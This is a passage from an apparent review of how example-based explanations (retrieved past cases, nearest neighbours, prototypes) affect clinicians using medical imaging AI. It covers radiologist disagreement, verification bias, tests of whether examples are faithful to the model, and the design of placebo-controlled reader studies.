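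Barnett and colleagues also chose recordings on which experts had agreed strongly. This gave them a dependable reference standard, but it left out the recordings hardest to read. In their full collection, two experts chose the same class only 52% of the time (kappa 0.42). A system trained on the experts' majority vote may well give less reliable advice on recordings where the vote was close, and its prototypes may then support the wrong class.

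The 24-point gain is consistent with the ChestAId results because Barnett and colleagues compared AI help with no help, whereas the ChestAId researchers compared two explanations of the same advice. Even if prototypes were also worse than boxes in an EEG system, its users would still benefit from the predictions.

### Explanations of every kind

Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 health professionals. Thirteen of these examined whether explanations affected performance. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two. The review did not restrict the kind of explanation, so these results cover much more than explanations by example. It also excluded studies as small as the ones on lung nodules and EEG.

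The ChestAId experiment compared two explanations with each other and never with unexplained advice, so it can't show what adding an explanation does. Jackson and colleagues nevertheless count it among the five studies in which performance improved, and among the three in which explanations led clinicians to accept wrong advice more often than unexplained advice did. Without it, performance improved in four studies out of twelve.

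Different vocabulary may have added to the confusion. The ChestAId researchers call boxes "local" explanations and prototypes "global" ones. Jackson and colleagues say global explanations are about a model's architecture and overall performance, and report that local ones work better. The review does not mention that the "global" explanation in this experiment was an example X-ray shown for each patient.

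Even a corrected count gives small and large studies equal weight, and a study that finds no effect may have been too small to detect one. How the explanations affected clinicians is more informative than the count. In some studies, explanations made clinicians more willing to accept correct advice or less trusting of wrong advice, while in others they made wrong advice more convincing. Jackson and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop trying to raise trust in general and aim for trust that matches how reliable the advice is.

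Most of this evidence comes from older or simulated systems. Jackson and colleagues searched for studies up to May 2025, but 12 of their 45 used simulated AI and only three used large language models, the technology behind current chatbots. The ChestAId findings may carry over to newer systems better than the others, because no model produced the advice and they concern how physicians respond to a format. The gains from the EEG system and the harm from Proto-Caps depend on how often the model was wrong, so both could change considerably with a more accurate model.

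Newer systems also need to be tested on whether their examples improve specialists' diagnoses. *This EEG Looks Like These EEGs* (2025) presents a model that explains each classification with five similar recordings. In its user study, five physicians ranked candidate recordings by their similarity to each of 100 inputs. Such a ranking can show whether specialists see the same resemblances as the model, but even if they do, the examples may not improve their diagnoses.

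## Why is it hard to say whether a shown case is the right one in radiology?

In the ChestAId study, radiologists had prepared the advice, so the researchers knew which of it was wrong. A radiologist with a real patient has no prepared answer to check against. To judge an example, someone has to know what the current patient and the patient in the example each have, and whether their scans are similar in a way that matters. Experts disagree about both the diagnoses and the similarity, and several studies have measured how much.

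### The patient's own diagnosis

In *Interobserver agreement regarding the Fleischner Society diagnostic criteria for usual interstitial pneumonia* (Westphalen, Torres and colleagues, 2022), five raters at a Brazilian hospital read the chest CTs of 44 patients with interstitial lung disease. Four were chest radiologists with 4 to 20 years of experience, and the fifth was a resident. They worked independently and knew only each patient's age and sex.

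For each scan, the raters listed one to three possible diagnoses, then sorted the scan into one of four categories by how well it fitted usual interstitial pneumonia. Usual interstitial pneumonia is a pattern of scarring, mostly at the base and outer edge of the lungs. It is typical of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), the most common interstitial lung disease and the one with the worst outlook.

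| Scans on which everyone agreed about | All five raters | Four chest radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| The category of the pattern | 25 of 44 (56.8%) | 28 of 44 (63.6%) |
| At least one of the possible diagnoses | 16 of 44 (36.4%) | 19 of 44 (43.2%) |
| The most likely diagnosis | 12 of 44 (27.3%) | 13 of 44 (29.5%) |

Kappa for the category was 0.59 among all five raters and 0.61 among the chest radiologists, which is respectable for a difficult group of diseases. Agreement on the diagnosis was much lower, partly because the raters named more than 20 diseases but chose among only four categories. Unanimity is also a strict standard, since three of the four chest radiologists agreed on the category in nine of the 16 scans that divided them. The raters would probably have agreed more often if they had been given a medical history.

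Even so, the figures show that the verdict on an example can depend on which radiologist gives it. Suppose an AI diagnoses hypersensitivity pneumonitis, a lung inflammation that inhaled particles can cause, and shows an earlier patient who had it. A radiologist who listed that disease as a possible diagnosis may find the example well chosen, while a colleague who didn't may call it irrelevant. A study that scores answers against a divided panel has the same problem. The raters' confidence is little help in choosing between their answers, because they barely agreed on how certain the most likely diagnosis was (kappa 0.19 to 0.21).

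### What the earlier patient's label rests on

The label on a retrieved case may be wrong too. Silva, Gonçalves and colleagues (2022), in *Computer-aided diagnosis through medical image retrieval in radiology*, used a public collection of 377,110 chest X-rays labelled from radiologists' written reports. Their main radiologist objected to the label "pneumonia" itself, on the grounds that a chest X-ray can suggest pneumonia but can't establish it. The radiologist also disagreed with individual labels. In one set of ten X-rays, two that were labelled as free of pneumonia looked to the radiologist like possible pneumonia.

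Asking more radiologists to check the labels would not remove all doubt. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) compared the labels of a chest X-ray dataset with the answers of two board-certified radiologists, who gave the same answer for 111 of the 150 X-rays they both read (kappa 0.462).

A tissue sample is stronger evidence. Spada and colleagues recommend that retrieved cases have documented follow-up and a diagnosis confirmed by tissue, microbiology, genetic testing or another accepted standard. But the pathology was inconclusive for seven of Westphalen's 44 patients, and specialists from several fields settled the diagnosis together. Two other patients kept a diagnosis of interstitial pneumonia of inconclusive cause.

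Westphalen and colleagues also cite a 2008 study of patients with IPF by Thomeer and colleagues, in which two pathologists agreed with a kappa of 0.30, compared with 0.40 among three radiologists. The lower figure may understate how well the pathologists agreed, because kappa falls when nearly every patient has the same disease. If two pathologists each call 90% of samples positive, they will agree on 82% by chance, so agreement on 88% gives a kappa of 0.33.

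### Patients who have a biopsy are not typical

If a hospital admitted only tissue-proven cases to its case base, the clearest cases would tend to be missing. A lung biopsy carries risks, so doctors mostly reserve it for patients whose diagnosis is in doubt. When the symptoms and the CT both clearly suggest IPF, they can make the diagnosis without a biopsy. Statisticians call it verification bias when whether a patient gets the confirming test depends on the findings under study.

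For example, doctors at a hypothetical hospital with 1,000 patients biopsy 5% of those whose scans look typical of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF) and 50% of the rest.

| Disease and scan | All patients | Patients with a biopsy |
|---|---|---|
| IPF, typical scan | 300 | 15 |
| IPF, atypical scan | 100 | 50 |
| Other disease, scan typical of IPF | 20 | 1 |
| Other disease, other scan | 580 | 290 |

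Three-quarters of the hospital's IPF patients have a typical scan, but only 15 of the 65 IPF patients in the tissue-proven case base do (23%). A system that searches this case base for an example of IPF will mostly find atypical scans. A new patient with a typical scan should be the easiest to explain by example, but the case base has only 16 scans that look typical.

The same bias distorts tests of radiologists. If they recognise IPF in 95% of typical scans and 60% of atypical ones, they will recognise it in 86% of the hospital's IPF patients but score 68% in a test that uses only the tissue-proven cases.

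Westphalen's sample looks like such a collection. Depending on the rater, only 4.5% to 15.9% of the scans showed the typical pattern, and 54.5% to 63.6% suggested a disease other than IPF. Without figures for the hospital's patients who did not have a biopsy, the size of the bias is unknown. The bias could also have lowered the raters' agreement on diagnoses, since doctors had presumably found many of these patients hard to diagnose.

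The hospital could fill the gap with patients whom specialists diagnosed without a biopsy, but those specialists relied partly on the CT. If they called a case IPF because the scan looked typical, the case isn't independent proof that typical scans mean IPF. A radiologist who sees it as an example learns what specialists call such a scan, which is useful, but not whether they were right. Following patients for years can provide evidence that depends less on the first scan.

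### Two radiologists, the same pair of scans

Even if both diagnoses were certain, radiologists would still have to decide whether the scans are similar. In *Evaluation of retrieval accuracy and visual similarity in content-based image retrieval*, Choe, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested a search tool for obstructive lung disease, in which damaged lung tissue or thickened airways make it hard to breathe out. The tool compared measurements of emphysema (destroyed lung tissue), airway walls and small blood vessels. For each of 50 query scans, it retrieved the five closest from a database of 600.

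Two chest radiologists with 15 and 12 years of experience then rated all 250 pairs on a scale with written criteria. They considered the amount, size, distribution and type of emphysema, and the thickness of the airway walls. A pair scored 5 if all features were similar, 4 if two or three were, 3 if one was, and 2 if none were. A score of 1 was for scans with too little disease to judge.

One radiologist gave a 4 or 5 to 133 pairs (53.2%) and the other to 191 (76.4%), so only one of them considered at least 58 of the pairs highly similar. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.52. This measure treats a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 2 against a 5.

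Much of the gap between the two radiologists' scores could come from one being stricter. Both gave lower scores to scans further down the tool's list, so they agreed to some extent about which matches were better. But strictness doesn't explain everything, because the radiologist with the lower scores overall gave a perfect 5 to at least one scan for 38 of the 50 queries, compared with 36 for the more generous one.

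Asking radiologists to choose between cases instead of scoring them removes differences in how strictly they score. In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, two radiologists chose which of two X-rays was clinically more similar to a reference X-ray. They made the same choice in 73 of 100 trials (kappa 0.459), where two people guessing would agree in about 50. Any search tool could match their choices at most 86.5% of the time on average, because it would have to differ from one of them in each of the other 27 trials. The 18 public AI models in the study matched one radiologist's choices in only 42.7% to 51.3% of 300 trials, about as often as guessing would, so a model's nearest neighbour may well differ from the case a radiologist would pick.

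Choe and colleagues also tested their tool without relying on opinions about similarity. They queried it with follow-up scans of 50 patients whose scans from about three years earlier were in the database. A radiologist had confirmed that each patient's lungs looked essentially unchanged, so the earlier scan should have been among the closest matches. The tool ranked it first for 20 patients and in the top five for about two-thirds. Yet for almost every query, each radiologist rated at least one of the five retrieved scans as highly similar. A tool can evidently miss an excellent match and still return scans that look right. In practice, the radiologist needs a scan of a different patient, and nobody knows in advance which of those is closest.

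### When matching is easier

Agreement was much higher in Shmueli, Bressem and Hope (2026), *A dataset of clinically similar image pairs from citation-linked case reports*. A case report describes a single patient, often with a rare disease, and doctors who write one tend to cite earlier reports of similar patients. Shmueli and colleagues used these citations to find 86,144 pairs of matching images. Without being given the images, language models read each pair of linked reports, identified why one cited the other, compared the two patients, and then matched figures by their captions.

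A medical physicist and a resident physician checked 163 randomly chosen pairs. They initially agreed on 151 (kappa 0.70), and after discussion they judged that 147 matched (90.2%). Of the ten pairs that did not match, four differed in the type of scan, six in the part of the body, and none in diagnosis.

The reviewers had an easier task than Choe's radiologists. They had to decide whether two images shared a type of scan, a body region and a kind of abnormality, and they could read the titles and abstracts of both reports, which often name the disease. The matching rule also ignores severity, how suddenly the disease began, the side of the body and the angle of the image, so a small abscess in the left lung would match a large one in the right. Under this rule, almost any two of Choe's scans that showed emphysema would match, and most of the disagreement between the two radiologists would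 disappear.

The dataset is a reasonable starting point for testing whether a search tool finds the right kind of disease. But it can't show that a retrieved image is wrong, because it lists only matches, and two images it doesn't pair may still show the same thing. So a radiologist among the researchers separately judged the top five results for 17 CT queries, each with a short description of the finding. Twelve of the 17 searches passed the lenient test of returning at least one image with the right diagnosis.

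### Similar for what purpose?

Silva and colleagues studied what the matching rule leaves out. They wanted a search tool to rank X-rays by disease and severity, and began with pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. They show one patient's X-ray with candidates from a set of ten. The candidate that most resembled it overall was the one their main radiologist ranked last for disease and severity. The disease often occupies a small part of the picture, so two X-rays can look alike almost everywhere but differ in the part that shows the disease.

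The radiologist ranked ten candidates for each of ten patients with or without an effusion. In a second test, on possible pneumonia, the radiologist ranked ten candidates for each of five patients. Silva and colleagues checked several tools against these rankings. A standard formula that compares whole images did worst. The best tool compared saliency maps instead of the X-rays, so it focused on the regions that had mattered for classification.

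They scored each ranking with a formula that gives most weight to the top positions:

score = sum of (2^r − 1) / log₂(i + 1), divided by the same sum for the radiologist's own order

Here i is a candidate's position in the tool's list, and r is its relevance, which falls in steps of 0.5 from 5.5 for the radiologist's first choice to 1 for the last. A perfect ranking scores 1. The best tool scored above 0.88 for four of the five pneumonia patients, which is less impressive than it looks because a random order of ten X-rays scores about 0.70 on average, and even the exact reverse of the radiologist's order scores 0.51.

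Two other radiologists ranked the candidates in each test, and their rankings differed from the main radiologist's. Silva and colleagues consider the best tool a success because it scored within the range of these two radiologists. The comparison is fair, but the more the radiologists disagree, the easier it is for a tool to pass. There were also only 15 queries in total.

Severity is only one feature a doctor might want to match. According to Spada and colleagues, the important similarities for a diagnosis are the shape of the abnormality and a confirmed tissue type. When judging whether a treatment works, doctors need cases with a similar change in volume over time. In an emergency, location and urgency matter. A doctor might therefore need one example when diagnosing a lung tumour and a different one for the same patient three months into chemotherapy.

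Most search tools use a single embedding for all these purposes, so one distance has to represent every kind of similarity. Spada and colleagues write that no existing system lets clinicians choose the kind of similarity they need when they search. The sliders in SMILY, the search tool for tissue images, come close, but they cover only particular features that pathologists have defined.

### Alike on the scan, different in the patient

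An example can mislead even when its scan looks the same as the patient's. One of Westphalen's patients was a 74-year-old woman with typical usual interstitial pneumonia. All five raters saw honeycombing in her lungs, and the biopsy confirmed the pattern, but her doctors concluded that rheumatoid arthritis had probably caused the scarring. An AI that called her disease IPF could show an earlier IPF patient with the same honeycombing, and comparing the two images would not reveal the mistake.

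How often a scan pattern matches the disease found under the microscope depends on who the patients are. Westphalen and colleagues cite work by Brownell and colleagues on scans in the "probable" category for usual interstitial pneumonia. In a group of patients where the disease was common, 94.4% of those with such a scan had it under the microscope, compared with only 62.5% in a group where it was less common. The same example would therefore be good evidence in the first group and much weaker evidence in the second. A hospital that borrows its case base from a specialist centre could easily overlook this difference.

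Cases that look alike may also be changing differently over time. Two lung nodules may look identical today, although one has not changed in years and the other has doubled in size since the last scan. Spada and colleagues point out that, conversely, patients with quite different scans may be following the same course. They propose searching for similar sequences of scans instead of single images, but few public datasets record how a disease developed, and anonymizing the data often removes the dates too.

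### What a colleague would add

To convince each other, radiologists explain their reasoning as well as showing the image. Kaufman and Kirsh (2023), in *Explainable AI And Visual Reasoning*, observed seven radiologists and six residents as they explained 12 chest X-rays to other practitioners. The speakers usually began by pointing to a region. They named what they saw there in medical terms, drew a conclusion, and related it to the patient's situation and the next step. They also said how sure they were and mentioned alternatives. In a simplified example, a speaker points out a hazy patch, says it might be a ground-glass opacity, suspects COVID because there is a pandemic, and says they would order a CT.

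Kaufman and Kirsh argue that AI explanations don't show how to get from what is visible to what it means. They criticize heatmaps, and they did not test examples or measure whether any explanation improved decisions. But a past X-ray shown without comment has the same gap, because it doesn't indicate which part the radiologist should look at or why the resemblance supports the diagnosis.

Surveys of radiologists suggest the same thing. Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, questioned 46 radiologists and residents, and 44 of them said they use important imaging features to explain a diagnosis to colleagues. For their own decisions, 18 said similar cases sometimes help and another 15 said they usually do. These answers are opinions, and the ChestAId experiment showed that physicians may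 notice little of an explanation's effect on them. Still, the answers suggest that most radiologists are open to examples and would use imaging features to argue from them.

*CheXplain* (2020), a design study for AI on chest X-rays, distinguishes explaining how an AI reached its output from justifying that output with outside evidence, such as contrasting X-rays, the patient's history or how common the disease is. It lists justifying why two images are clinically similar or different as an open problem for developers.

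For the woman with rheumatoid arthritis, a useful display would mark and label the honeycombing on both her scan and the earlier patient's, and show how doctors had confirmed the earlier diagnosis. It would also show that the earlier patient did not have arthritis, which would give the radiologist a reason to question the AI's diagnosis of IPF.

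## How can one check that an example reflects what the model used?

A developer can test whether a model relied on a shown case by changing the model or its training data and seeing whether the examples or the output change. Radiologists often disagree about whether two scans are alike, but these tests don't require them to agree. A model that diagnoses from something medically irrelevant can still pass them, and its examples will then accurately reflect that irrelevant feature.

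### Class labels and random weights

In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) set out minimum requirements for choosing examples and tried 14 measures of closeness on six standard datasets of images, text and tables. In their identical-class test, the past case closest to the query must have the label that the model predicted for the query, and the score is the share of queries that meet this requirement.

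They also ran a stricter version, the identical-subclass test. They merged each dataset's classes at random into two large ones and trained a model to tell only those two apart. If cats and lorries end up in the same large class, the example given for a cat should still be a cat.

The model randomisation test checks whether the choice of examples depends on the model at all. The developer ranks all past cases by closeness to the query, first with the trained model and then with a copy whose weights are random, and compares the two rankings:

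rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of past cases. Suppose four X-rays rank 1, 2, 3 and 4 with the trained model and 2, 4, 1 and 3 with the random one. The differences are 1, 2, 2 and 1, their squares add to 10, and the correlation is 1 − 60/60 = 0. A measure passes if the correlation is close to 0. A correlation of 1 would mean the same examples come up whatever the model has learned.

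| Measure of closeness | Randomisation test | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance between raw inputs | failed | 61.5% | 64.4% |
| Straight-line distance between last-layer embeddings | passed | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| Cosine similarity across all hidden layers | failed | 87.1% | 73.8% |
| Influence function | passed | 37.2% | 30.9% |
| Cosine similarity between gradients | passed | 99.6% | 75.3% |

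A case's gradient describes how training on that case would change the model's weights. An influence function estimates how much training on the case affected the model's answer to the query.

Failing the randomisation test is strong evidence against a measure, because if it selects the same examples for an untrained network, those examples can't show what the trained network learned. Passing is only weak evidence in its favour, as the influence function passed but often returned the same few unusual training cases whatever the query's class.

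Hanawa and colleagues treat the two class tests as tests of plausibility. A user shown a dog as the reason for the answer "cat" may stop trusting a model that is right. But when the prediction is pneumonia, any pneumonia X-ray passes the identical-class test. Placebo examples drawn at random from the predicted class each time would therefore score 100%, and they would also change when the model's weights did. The class tests also use only the example's label. Poché and colleagues point out that the model may predict a different class for the example, which makes the example a confusing reason for the prediction.

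On the subclass test, last-layer embeddings did no better than raw inputs. Liu and colleagues designed their human-compatible embedding to correct a similar weakness.

Hanawa and colleagues recommend the gradient measure, but part of its 99.6% comes from its construction. For a simple linear classifier, they show that it equals

cos(r, r′) × cos(x, x′)

where x and x′ are the two inputs, and r and r′ are the model's probabilities minus the labels, with the predicted class standing in for the query's label. Suppose the model gives the query a 90% probability of pneumonia and 10% of normal. Then r is (0.9 − 1, 0.1 − 0), or (−0.1, 0.1). A past pneumonia to which the model gives 80% has (−0.2, 0.2), which points the same way, so the first factor is 1. For every normal X-ray it is −1. With two classes, then, this measure penalises the other class and ranks the remaining cases by how similar the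 raw inputs are. In a deep network the gradient also depends on the hidden layers, so the measure does reflect more of the model there.

### Nearest neighbours that give the same answers

If a nearest-neighbour model is supposed to stand in for a network, as in a twin system, the two should give the same answers. The usual measure is simple:

agreement = test cases where the neighbours' vote matches the network's output ÷ all test cases

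In *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks Using Case-Based Reasoning*, Kenny and Keane (2019) tested several ways of weighting features on benchmark datasets, measuring how well the neighbours found with each one matched the network's predictions. Weighting each feature by its contribution to the prediction did best. Poché and colleagues caution that these contributions come from the same methods as saliency maps, and that researchers have questioned whether those methods capture how a network works.

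High agreement can also arise without any shared reasoning. Suppose a network and an unrelated nearest-neighbour model each get 90% of cases right on a two-class task, and their errors are independent. They will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases, but on only 10% of the cases the network gets wrong. Agreement on the network's errors, reported separately, would therefore be a much better test of whether the neighbours reflect the network. Even then, the figure applies to the neighbours as a whole and doesn't establish that the particular neighbour shown to a user reflects what the network used.

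### Training again without the shown cases

The most direct test is to remove a shown case from the training data, train the model again and see what happens to its answer:

influence = loss without the case − loss with the case

The loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to its original answer. If retraining the model without a past case lowers p from 0.90 to 0.60, the loss rises from 0.11 to 0.51, so the influence of that case is about 0.41 (calculated from the unrounded losses). Retraining once for every past case takes too long, so developers use influence functions to estimate the result.

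A developer who retrains the model without the three pneumonia X-rays shown as examples should also, in a separate run, retrain it without three random pneumonia X-rays. If removing the shown X-rays changes the model's answer clearly more, that is good evidence that the answer depended on them. If the answer doesn't change, that is only weak evidence that it didn't depend on them, because thousands of similar X-rays may remain in the training data. Each run needs repeating because training involves chance. The test doesn't apply if the examples come from an archive that the model never trained on.

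Kenny and colleagues ran a related test for the boxes in their feature-highlighting program. They covered the parts of the training images their method had marked as important, then trained the network further. On photographs of birds, accuracy fell to 45.86%, compared with 61.55% when they covered random parts. On ImageNet the gap was much smaller (65.68% against 68.41%). So the marked parts mattered to the network, at least for birds. But the test can't show whether a particular neighbour affected a particular answer, because it covered parts of images and measured accuracy over a whole test set.

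### A hospital's tag on the X-ray

These tests can conflict with medical judgment. Suppose a network learned to recognise pneumonia from a collection in which one hospital's X-rays carried a small printed tag. Those X-rays came from a ward for pneumonia patients, so the network learned to rely on the tag. The hospital now uses the network with a newer case base, in which the tag appears on X-rays from every department.

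A new patient has heart failure, which can make the lungs look hazy, as pneumonia does. The network outputs "pneumonia". The table shows how much the tag and the haze each contribute to the pneumonia score, and the straight-line distance between each past X-ray's contributions and the new patient's.

| X-ray | Diagnosis | Contribution of tag | Contribution of haze | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
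| New patient | heart failure | 4.0 | 0.3 | – |
| A | broken rib | 4.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| B | normal | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| C | pneumonia | 0.0 | 0.3 | 4.0 |
| D | heart failure | 0.0 | 0.2 | 4.0 |

The nearest neighbours are A, which shows a broken rib, and B, which shows a healthy chest. Both are useless as medical matches, but a reader who notices the tag on all three X-rays has found the fault. The developer can confirm it by covering the tag on the new patient's X-ray and running the network again.

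Now suppose a separate program picks the examples and is allowed to show only pneumonia cases whose lungs look like the patient's. It shows C. The match looks convincing and the tag isn't visible, so the radiologist has less reason to doubt a wrong diagnosis. The program also leaves out D, the past case that might have suggested the right diagnosis.

C passes the identical-class test, while A and B fail it. Randomising the network's weights would reveal the problem with C, because the separate program would still choose C as long as the predicted class stayed the same. Whether the neighbours' vote agrees with the network depends on which labels are counted. The true labels of A and B contradict the network's answer, but the network classifies both as pneumonia because of their tags, so a vote based on its own outputs reproduces its answer.

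Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, built real networks with this kind of fault. In one experiment, they pasted the hospital tag "MGH" onto hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty and trained a network to sort hand X-rays by bone age. To check whether a network relied on the tag, they added it to X-rays that the network had placed in other age groups and counted how many moved to the pre-puberty group. They treated a network as faulty if more than 85% moved.

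Adebayo and colleagues then ranked the training images with influence functions. When the query had the tag, a faulty network's top-ranked images included more tagged ones than a sound network's. But the tagged images also shared a label, so the faulty network could look better on a same-class score, which they warn gives "illusory confidence". When the query had no tag, they could not distinguish the two networks by this score. A developer who doesn't suspect the tag and happens to inspect untagged X-rays may get no warning.

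They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a network that identified dog breeds. People given neither an explanation nor a warning about possible faults gave both the sound and the faulty network a median rating of 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. With examples, the median was 3 for both. The examples made people more cautious but didn't help them tell the two networks apart. Warning people about the possible faults didn't change these medians. Nearest neighbours might do better, because influence functions often picked examples from the wrong class in Hanawa's tests.

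### Prototypes that match for reasons nobody can see

Prototype models such as ProtoPNet avoid part of this difficulty because they classify using the comparisons they display. Chen and colleagues also report that the patches closest to a prototype generally show the same thing, such as the heads of black-footed albatrosses.

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, found that a network can match images on different features from those a person sees. They compressed the photographs of 100 of the 200 bird species in JPEG format, which discards fine detail and leaves traces that people barely notice. A network trained on this collection identified 80.19% of test photographs with the same compression, but only 44.75% of the originals. Its prototypes looked like ordinary parts of birds, with no sign that the compression mattered. Like the hospital tag, the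 compression gave the network a clue unrelated to the subject of the image, but even an attentive reader could not have spotted it in a faithful example. Compressing training images at random largely solved the problem, with accuracies of 74.70% and 76.32% on the same two tests.

In another experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues added noise too faint for people to see, which made a network match its prototype of a bird's head to a bird's belly while still naming the right species. The noise moved at least one of the network's five strongest matches to a different place in 199 of 200 photographs. They designed the noise to have this effect, so the result doesn't show how often such matches occur in ordinary use. Both experiments used birds, but they expect the problem to matter more in medical images, where people are less likely to spot an absurd match.

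In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) measured the mismatch between lay people's similarity ratings and the models' scores, again using birds. For ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree, the correlation was only 0.06. They found no significant correlation for ProtoPNet, but the published p-values imply only about ten data points per correlation, too few to detect even a moderate relationship. People also believed 53.6% of ProtoPNet's wrong predictions and 62.8% of ProtoTree's.

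*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises the study for asking people to rate vague qualities on a fine scale and for hiding the models' scores from them. These are fair objections to the study's exact figures, but they don't account for Hoffmann's results, which involved no ratings.

*This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 papers on such models and lists the difference between human and computed similarity as still unresolved. It reports that in medical images the models often learn prototypes irrelevant to the task, and that training the same model again can produce different ones. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) tackles prototypes that mix several features. In artificial pictures of birds, its method split a prototype covering both a red wing and a leg into two, one of which showed only the leg. Splitting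 makes a prototype easier to read, but a person may still misjudge whether its colour or its shape produced the match. Elhadri and colleagues suggest changing one property of the image, such as its colour, and checking whether the prototype still matches.

Their review also includes a medical case in which prototypes were useful for auditing. A network that classified skin lesions had learned a prototype of the coloured patches that appeared only in photographs of benign lesions. Anyone who looked at that prototype could see that the network was using something other than the skin.

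### Faithful to the model or useful to the patient?

Researchers disagree about which property an explanation needs first. Hoffmann and colleagues see no value in a description that doesn't match the model's internal reasoning, however easy it is to understand. Hanawa and colleagues likewise want to rule out examples that ignore the model, because such examples can mislead users. Liu and colleagues take the same side when they object, as discussed earlier, to taking examples from a separate similarity model.

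Kim and colleagues instead judge explanations by whether they help people make decisions, in particular whether they help people tell right predictions from wrong ones. On this view, a past case is useful to a radiologist if it helps them reach the right diagnosis, whatever the network computed. *CheXplain* distinguishes explaining an output from justifying it, and both views have a place under that distinction, which *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI* traces to work from 2005.

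When auditing a model, faithfulness comes first. An auditor who wants to know whether a network relies on a hospital's tag learns nothing from an X-ray that another program chose because the lungs look similar. But faithfulness isn't enough, as Adebayo's participants showed when they failed to identify the faulty network. An auditor also needs many queries, including some with the suspected marker, and must be able to edit images and rerun the network.

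For diagnosing a patient, benefit is the better standard. Even if the new patient did have pneumonia, A and B might lead the radiologist to reject the network's correct answer. C or D might help if the display presents them as reference cases, not as the network's reasons. A radiologist who believes that the network reasoned from C will wrongly take a good match as a sign that the network is reliable.

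Benefit is also much harder to establish. Showing that examples improve diagnoses takes clinicians, patients with known diagnoses and a fair comparison, whereas a developer can randomise a network's weights without recruiting anyone. A survey cited in *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI* found that fewer than 1% of papers on case-based explanation reported a controlled user study.

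## Which comparisons show that the examples made the difference?

When a physician sees an AI's diagnosis with four past cases and then diagnoses the patient correctly, the AI's diagnosis may have helped, the cases may have helped, or neither may have. Researchers can find out only by comparing that physician with others who saw something different. They can run such a reader study even if radiologists never agree on which past case was the right one to show, because they can change the rule that picks the examples and measure how the physicians' decisions change.

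### Six ways to show one patient

Suppose a model outputs "pneumonia" for a chest X-ray and ranks heart failure second. Researchers could present the X-ray under six conditions:

| Condition | AI diagnosis | Past cases on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| A. Unaided | none | none |
| B. Diagnosis only | pneumonia | none |
| C. Neighbours | pneumonia | the four pneumonia X-rays closest to the patient's |
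| D. Placebo | pneumonia | four pneumonia X-rays chosen without regard to the patient's |
| E. Neighbours without a diagnosis | none | the two closest pneumonia and the two closest heart failure X-rays |
| F. Both diagnoses | pneumonia | the same four X-rays as in E |

Four comparisons between them answer different questions:

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| C against B | the display of examples |
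| C against D | the selection of examples by similarity |
| E against A | retrieved cases as evidence, without AI advice |
| F against C | examples of the rival diagnosis as well as the predicted one |

A gain of C over B would show that examples helped, but not that the model chose them well. Any four pneumonia X-rays remind a physician what pneumonia looks like. The placebo condition splits the gain in two:

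gain of C over B = gain of D over B + gain of C over D

If accuracy were 70% with the diagnosis only, 74% with placebo examples and 75% with neighbours, four of the five percentage points gained would come from seeing any pneumonia cases at all. A hospital could then get most of the benefit from a page of textbook images.

Researchers need to make each comparison separately for right and wrong advice, because similarity may have opposite effects on the two. If the advice is pneumonia but the patient has heart failure, the neighbours in C are the pneumonia X-rays that look most like this patient's, and they may mislead a physician more than random ones would. Suppose neighbours raise accuracy by 4 points when the advice is right and lower it by 12 when it is wrong. If three-quarters of the advice is right, the average effect is 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 12 = 0, and a study that reported only the average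 would miss both effects. Conditions A and E contain no advice, but researchers can still sort their cases by whether the model was right.

### Making a fair placebo

Psychologists call an explanation without relevant information "placebic". *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) summarises several experiments with such explanations. In one, they strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier compared with no explanation. Another found that they could lead to misplaced trust, but a third found increased trust only when people thought the explanation came from a human. These results are still reason enough not to rely on condition B as the only control.

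Placebo examples should match the real ones in number, layout, labels and caption. Choosing them at random from the predicted class achieves this but can introduce another difference. If a model tends to return the same few clear, typical X-rays, random selection will pick subtle ones more often, and the study will partly compare clear images with subtle ones.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) avoided this problem by giving each case an explanation written for a different case. The task was to classify the size of an error, so the results can't be applied to diagnosis, but the method would work for past cases too. Take three patients whom the model diagnoses with pneumonia. In the placebo condition, the first patient's X-ray appears with the second patient's neighbours, the second's with the third's, and the third's with the first's. Each set of examples then appears equally often as the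 real neighbours and as the placebo, so image quality can't explain a difference between C and D. Researchers should swap only between patients with the same AI diagnosis, and check that the swapped examples are further from the query than the real neighbours.

The caption "The AI found these cases similar" is false in the placebo condition, so the researchers would need an ethics committee to approve the deception and would have to tell participants about it afterwards. The caption "Earlier patients with pneumonia" is true in both conditions, but physicians may not see the cases as the AI's reasons. A study of explanations probably needs the first caption, while a study of reference cases can use the second.

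None of the physician studies described above included placebo examples. The closest comparison comes from Liu and colleagues, whose lay participants diagnosed chest X-rays no better with a standard model's neighbours than with random examples. Those participants never saw the AI's diagnosis, so the result relates more to E than to C.

Even a clear advantage of C over D would not prove that the neighbours were faithful to the model, because cases chosen by an unrelated program might have helped just as much. The tests in the previous section are still needed to check faithfulness.

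### When labels give the answer away

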